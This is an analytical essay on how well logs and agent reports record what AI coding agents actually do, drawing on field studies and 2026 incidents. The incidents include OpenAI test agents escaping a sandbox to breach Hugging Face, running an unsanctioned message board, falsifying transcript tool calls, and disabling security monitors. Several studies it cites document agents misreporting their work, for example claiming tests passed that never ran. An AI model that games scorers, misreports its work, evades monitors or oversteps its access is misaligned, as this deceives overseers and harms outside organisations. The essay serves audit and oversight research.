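*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding-agent sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers whose sessions were collected chose to install a tool that records their work with agents, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions.

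The researchers compared the plan the agent stated, the harness's log of tool calls, and the agent's final message. A language model split each plan into steps and each final message into claims. The researchers then sorted the steps, calls and claims into six types of action: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing task lists or other agents, and everything else.

| Measure | Meaning | Average | Sessions |
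|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order | 0.357 | 2,646 |
| Omission | Share of logged calls that no claim in the report refers to | 0.906 | 5,115 |
| Recoverability | How well a model can reconstruct the logged types of action from the report alone, from 0 to 1 | 0.202 | 5,289 |
| Repair | How much better the report fits the plan than the log, from −1 to 1 | 0.105 | 2,327 |

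On average, a report referred to about one call in eleven, mostly because reports are short. The median session had 59 calls, the median report had four claims, and each claim could match only one call. A session with those numbers would have an omission score of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim were accurate. The score therefore doesn't measure dishonesty, but final reports that omit this many calls can't serve as a record of actions.

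An omission rate for the calls that matter most would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give one for the 1,148 commands in the log that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A short report is also a weak warning sign, since omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The repair measure shows whether agents report what they planned instead of what they did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Repair rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports revert towards the plan when agents abandon it.

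Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and repair can't be positive. The definitions don't require repair to be positive when divergence is high, so high-divergence sessions are better evidence for the conclusion than the correlation is.

### Claims that the work is done

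Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure overstatement. Using matching rules and a language model, they found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 55. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, but they accepted only 36. They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3% figure, although they think the true rate is higher because the model's errors tended to favour the agent.

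One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another said it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied on developers' objections instead. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, so their data probably overlap heavily with the sessions above. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about the agent, then discarded those without enough evidence in a second pass. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

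In 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640), the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for example by claiming that an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. Even if each of these episodes came from a different session, together they would affect less than 18% of sessions. But the count includes only cases where a developer noticed and objected in the conversation. If an agent falsely claimed to have run the tests and nobody checked, the claim would not be counted.

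The share of episodes with inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so agents didn't necessarily misreport more often. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line and code-editor sessions separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. The overall growth may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of episodes.

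A third approach compares the report with the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They scored how well each description matched the size of the change, the types of file it touched and the kind of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. In a hand-checked sample it detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, so it probably missed others.

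The researchers also classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it understated what it had changed. Some of the false claims may come from unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The 1.7% rate can't be compared directly with the 35.3% above, because many claims in final reports concern tests or deployments, which a list of code changes can't confirm.

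### Calls that changed before they ran

An agent can also accurately report the call it sent and still be wrong about what happened. Yang and colleagues studied 47,828 shell calls (text commands for the operating system) from 261 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows. Six developers at one company ran these sessions over 11 weeks.

A command passes through five stages, which the paper calls hops, and any of them can change it. The harness converts the call to text, a wrapper adds its own commands, the shell interprets the result, the operating system passes the arguments on, and the target program interprets them again.

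Running old commands again could do damage, so the researchers replayed each one with a substitute, called a witness, that reported what it received and executed nothing. A shell can interpret two different texts the same way, so they used the receiving program's own parser to compare the sent and received texts. Two people separately labelled 120 pairs of these texts, and the method was correct on all 115 pairs in the reference set.

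The main results cover 11,982 "exposed" calls, which contained something likely to change, such as embedded code, backslashes, certain quoted arguments or very long text.

| Harness and shell | Exposed calls | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 (12.0%) |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 (5.2%) |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 (8.3%) |

The 1,199 changed calls are about 2.5% of all the shell calls. Claude Code's Bash wrapper turned pairs of backslashes into single ones, and 535 of the 663 affected calls that ran (80.7%) executed the wrong action with no reported error. The wrapper also cut off very long commands, but those calls failed visibly.

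These rates shouldn't be applied to other systems. Claude Code changed none of the calls tested on Linux, where it passes the command to the shell as a single argument. However, all ten harnesses in the study changed some calls on at least one operating system.

The proposed repair, INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty stage doesn't interpret. For Claude Code, it saves the command in a file for the shell to read. If no route would preserve the command, INTACT refuses it and tells the agent what it didn't run. In the company's sessions it rerouted 3,577 calls, 227 of which would otherwise have changed. None of the rerouted calls that ran had changed, and the typical delay was 4 milliseconds. In benchmark tests, Yang and colleagues repaired the path and replayed the agents' recorded actions. This fixed 137 of 173 failures that involved a changed call, and none of 187 that didn't.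 Yang and colleagues evaluated their own tool, so an independent test would be useful. An operator who adopts INTACT should also log the full command, because the new instruction to the shell mainly names a file.

### A complete list of calls can be wrong about actions

A tool gateway records a call before the tool server carries it out, so the log won't include any change the server makes to the values in the call. Yang and colleagues sent awkward values, such as text with quotation marks or line breaks, to 22 MCP servers, and 10 of the servers changed at least one value. One server, asked to write a file called `a:b` on Windows, put the text in a hidden part of a file called `a` and reported success. A gateway in front of that server would have logged the original request and a successful result.

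In an invented example, the shop's agent asks a tool server to delete a folder called `orders old`. The server passes the name to a shell without quotation marks, so the shell treats it as two names and deletes a folder called `orders`. The gateway's log includes every call, but as a record of deletions it fails both occurrence and completeness, because it lists a deletion that never happened and omits the one that did. Comparing it with the file system's log would reveal both errors.

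An auditor therefore needs records of effects as well as the gateway's log. The final state alone may not be enough. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, a 2026 laboratory study, researchers planted a file that could run in place of a legitimate software component. One agent claimed the file had never run, although an audit log recorded 19 executions. Another agent deleted the evidence the file left behind, so only the file-system log still showed that the file had run.

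A log of effects can also mislead an auditor who doesn't check the final state. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, notes that an effect can be logged as completed even though the files never reached the required state. The study checked claims against effect logs, final states and output files together, and found contradictions in 13 of 33 runs.

### When the harness log is the standard

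Most of the field evidence depends on transcripts that the harness wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the log as reliable because the agent doesn't write it, but that makes it independent only of the model's text. Harness logs can still omit calls, as SWE-agent's did. If a log lacked a command that ran, an honest report of that command would count as unsupported.

| Study | What it treats as the truth | What it can't detect |
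|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | The harness's log of tool calls | Calls missing from the log, and calls that changed after the harness logged them |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers' objections in the transcript | False claims that nobody noticed or mentioned |
| Gong and colleagues | The code changes in the pull request | False claims about anything outside the code |
| Yang and colleagues, Windows sessions | What the witness received when they replayed recorded calls | Calls missing from the transcripts |

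SWE-chat could support a stricter test because Baumann and colleagues link parts of each session to the code the developer saved in Git. Researchers could check claims about edits against that code instead of the transcript. To check claims about tests or deployments, they would need records from the systems that ran them.

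## Incidents of 2026 and the records that revealed them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took nine days to realise its own agents were responsible. Both companies later published accounts, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts and messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

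### One server between the agents and the internet

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and got software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI hosted internally. Flaws in this server gave the agents their "principal egress path" to the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some other research runs also had limited web access through a cache.

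The package server was close to being a chokepoint, but its log would have been weak evidence that the record of agents' actions was complete. Until early July, many research runs shared one credential, so the credential couldn't identify an individual agent. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server, so its records were no longer safe from them. In July they also took over a machine on the internet and worked from there, and the package server couldn't record what that machine did. Three of the four premises for a complete gateway log were therefore in doubt: attribution, retention and passage.

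Warning signs appeared long before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found it and added their own notes, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. The company's staff and tools then detected several signs of trouble.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the server in this way in June |
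| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | They took it offline, kept its storage and brought up a clean replacement. Tests resumed on 7 July |
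| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests and found the connection a day later |

OpenAI concedes in its report that in early July the leaders of its incident response were unaware of the message board or its significance. More complete logs might not have helped, because responders had already found the board in June. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, but it had mainly monitored such reasoning in coding work by its staff. The company says the monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

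### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from its own records. Its anomaly detection software uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. By 13 July, two days after the agents first got into its systems, the company had locked out the remaining agents. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack.

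OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the intrusion, and had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

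Hugging Face could see the attack's effects but couldn't tell whose agents had caused them. OpenAI had transcripts that included the attack but hadn't linked them to the incident at Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection by comparing identifiers that appeared in both sets of records. Without Hugging Face's record of which credentials the attacker used, the match would have been harder to make.

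### Hugging Face's list of 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". For an audit, that qualification is more important than the number. The company rebuilt the list from the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. It retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own platform.

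Hugging Face's own logs would have given a shorter list. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 3,779 actions on 9 July and 7,677 on 11 July. The agents didn't find the Hugging Face credentials they used in the attack until 10 July. So about a fifth of the list dates from 9 July, when the agents were mostly working elsewhere, and Hugging Face knows of those actions only because it obtained the attackers' logs.

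The list probably has gaps as well. The agents also used other outside services to relay requests and store data, and an action that didn't involve the captured machine would be missing from its logs. Hugging Face's platform logs might include the action if it reached the company's systems. To find out how much is missing, someone would have to compare the list with OpenAI's transcripts in both directions.

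A count of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and quotes an account that every destructive cloud command the agents sent included `DryRun=True`, a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. A log that recorded the names of those commands but not their arguments would wrongly suggest that the agents had carried them out.

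The recovered entries were also hard to interpret. The agents had split up and encrypted some of the programs and data they sent, and Hugging Face used language models to decipher most of this material. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the responders had to sort through events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malware. Removing false leads without removing real actions takes judgment, so the final list depends partly on the people and models that cleaned it.

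Hugging Face inferred from the actions that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that about 700 agents had taken part and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Records of effects established that an intrusion had happened and what it had reached, but they were much weaker evidence of who did it and why.

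### Falsified tool calls in the transcripts

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and they worked together to find a way to cheat.

The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. The scorer didn't read them, but many agents worked on falsifying them because of this belief. At least 20% of the agents in the researchers' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some developed a method that made a transcript show one command while the system ran another, and shared it on the board.

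Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, easily recognised tests like this one. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but can't rule them out.

The 7% applies to a selected group, because OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, where the method was circulating. If no other agent used the method, the share among all the agents OpenAI started would be below 0.5%, but nobody has measured that share. The figure also doesn't cover agents doing ordinary work, which have less reason to fake a record.

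Even so, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a harness log. A falsified call leaves an entry in the right place, so the log would pass both a hash-chain check and a check for missing entries. To detect the falsification, an auditor would need a record from the machine that ran the command, kept where the agent couldn't alter it. Dai and colleagues had a harness disguise failed tests, and an auditor would need the same kind of record to detect that.

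To use this method of deception, an agent first had to take steps that were visible in its own transcript, so a careful reader could find those steps and treat everything after them as unreliable. The researchers also saw agents try to delete or rewrite earlier entries, but found none that had succeeded by 13 July.

OpenAI says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts they read. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote a stored entry. In the second case, both statements could be true, and the transcripts would still contain false results. Wijk and colleagues don't address the difference because they published their report before seeing OpenAI's.

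### How much the investigators could check

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, in late July, early August and mid-August. According to Wijk and colleagues, the later visits were partly to address gaps in the data they had received. They had about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and OpenAI supplied another set of 1,196 for the third, which overlapped with the first set. They revised their report substantially each time, which is a good reason to be cautious about findings from a single short visit.

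They checked the transcripts for completeness against a separate source, the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's environment restarted, and some transcripts seem to end early.

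A sample of 100 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty either way. It also covers only agents that posted on that board, so it excludes any that joined the attack without posting. Some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the package server. The researchers' understanding is consistent with that estimate, but they didn't investigate it carefully.

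The other limits concern access and scope:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The incidents in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July were outside the scope.
- The researchers didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, or ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.
- They could request data but couldn't take it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they couldn't run the main model involved.
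- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say that, except where they note it, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

They also needed a model to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the units of text that models process). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

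The investigation's judgments were more independent than its evidence, because OpenAI supplied both of its main sources. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. A sceptic who regards all of OpenAI as the party being audited would give more weight to Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI didn't control.

### Agents that disabled their monitors

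On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Having those credentials doesn't prove that the agents changed anything in the tool. In October, OpenAI found two agents that had weakened monitoring while doing routine coding work.

The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and was repairing a testing system on 3 October. It had been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The second ran on GPT-6 Astra and was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's connection to the monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October.

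In the first case, the monitor kept running and storing reports, according to Denar's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*, which relays a CNBC story. An auditor could still read those reports. In the second case, the program stopped reporting to the monitor, so an auditor would need another record of what the program did afterwards.

NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI also saw several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company is still investigating whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. Either way, a monitor isn't a chokepoint if the agent can edit the program that contains it. An operator could have the platform refuse to start any program without a monitor, and compare the list of running programs with the list of those sending reports.

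### Delays in discovery

OpenAI's public list of incidents had grown to 19 by mid-October. That month OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one case, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In another, a model got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell the evaluators.

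In a third incident, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request. A second model that was checking the answers marked some right and others wrong, but didn't consistently report the unauthorised access. In the fourth, an agent used outside services to reach the web from an environment that should have been isolated.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure |
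|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board | 12 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | By 5 August |
| Agents take control of the package server | 26 June | 5 July, after an outage | By 5 August |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; connected to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Purchase from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September, by OpenAI | October |
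| The three other cases from June | June | Two of them in August or September, by OpenAI | October |
| Security alerts switched off | 3 October | Date not given | Soon afterwards |
| Monitor removed from a program | By 6 October | 6 October, by OpenAI | Soon afterwards |

The fastest discovery of unauthorised access to an outside system came from the victim, Hugging Face, which took about two days. OpenAI took more than two months to find the wallet purchase in its own records. These cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hugging Face has a security team that many victims lack. The owner of an abandoned wallet, for example, might never notice a missing payment.

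The published details of the June cases describe actions that OpenAI knows about. The count of 147,451 rows is exact, but it covers one download and doesn't rule out others. The Hugging Face case has the best evidence of how complete the records are, and even there the investigators could only estimate what share of the activity their records covered.

Other counts from the autumn are larger. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In November, California sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has yet tested that allegation. The counts can all be correct, because one incident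 can affect several organisations and the public list may not include every failure in testing.

None of these counts gives a rate. Case reports can establish that a particular record exposed an action, or failed to, on one occasion, but not how often this happens, because they leave out undiscovered incidents and most of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Discovery delays also skew the list toward older incidents. Most of the 19 incidents date from May or June, but by mid-October OpenAI had had about four months to find a case from June and only a few weeks to find one from September, so agents may have behaved just as badly in September. The table also understates typical delays, because incidents that take longer to discover are more likely to be missing from it.

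To estimate a rate, an operator would have to choose runs at random and check each against a record that the agent couldn't alter. OpenAI has done part of this by using its latest review methods to look for misbehaviour in millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the training that preceded the incident. But its reviewers relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs, so they could have mistaken a successfully disguised call for an ordinary one.
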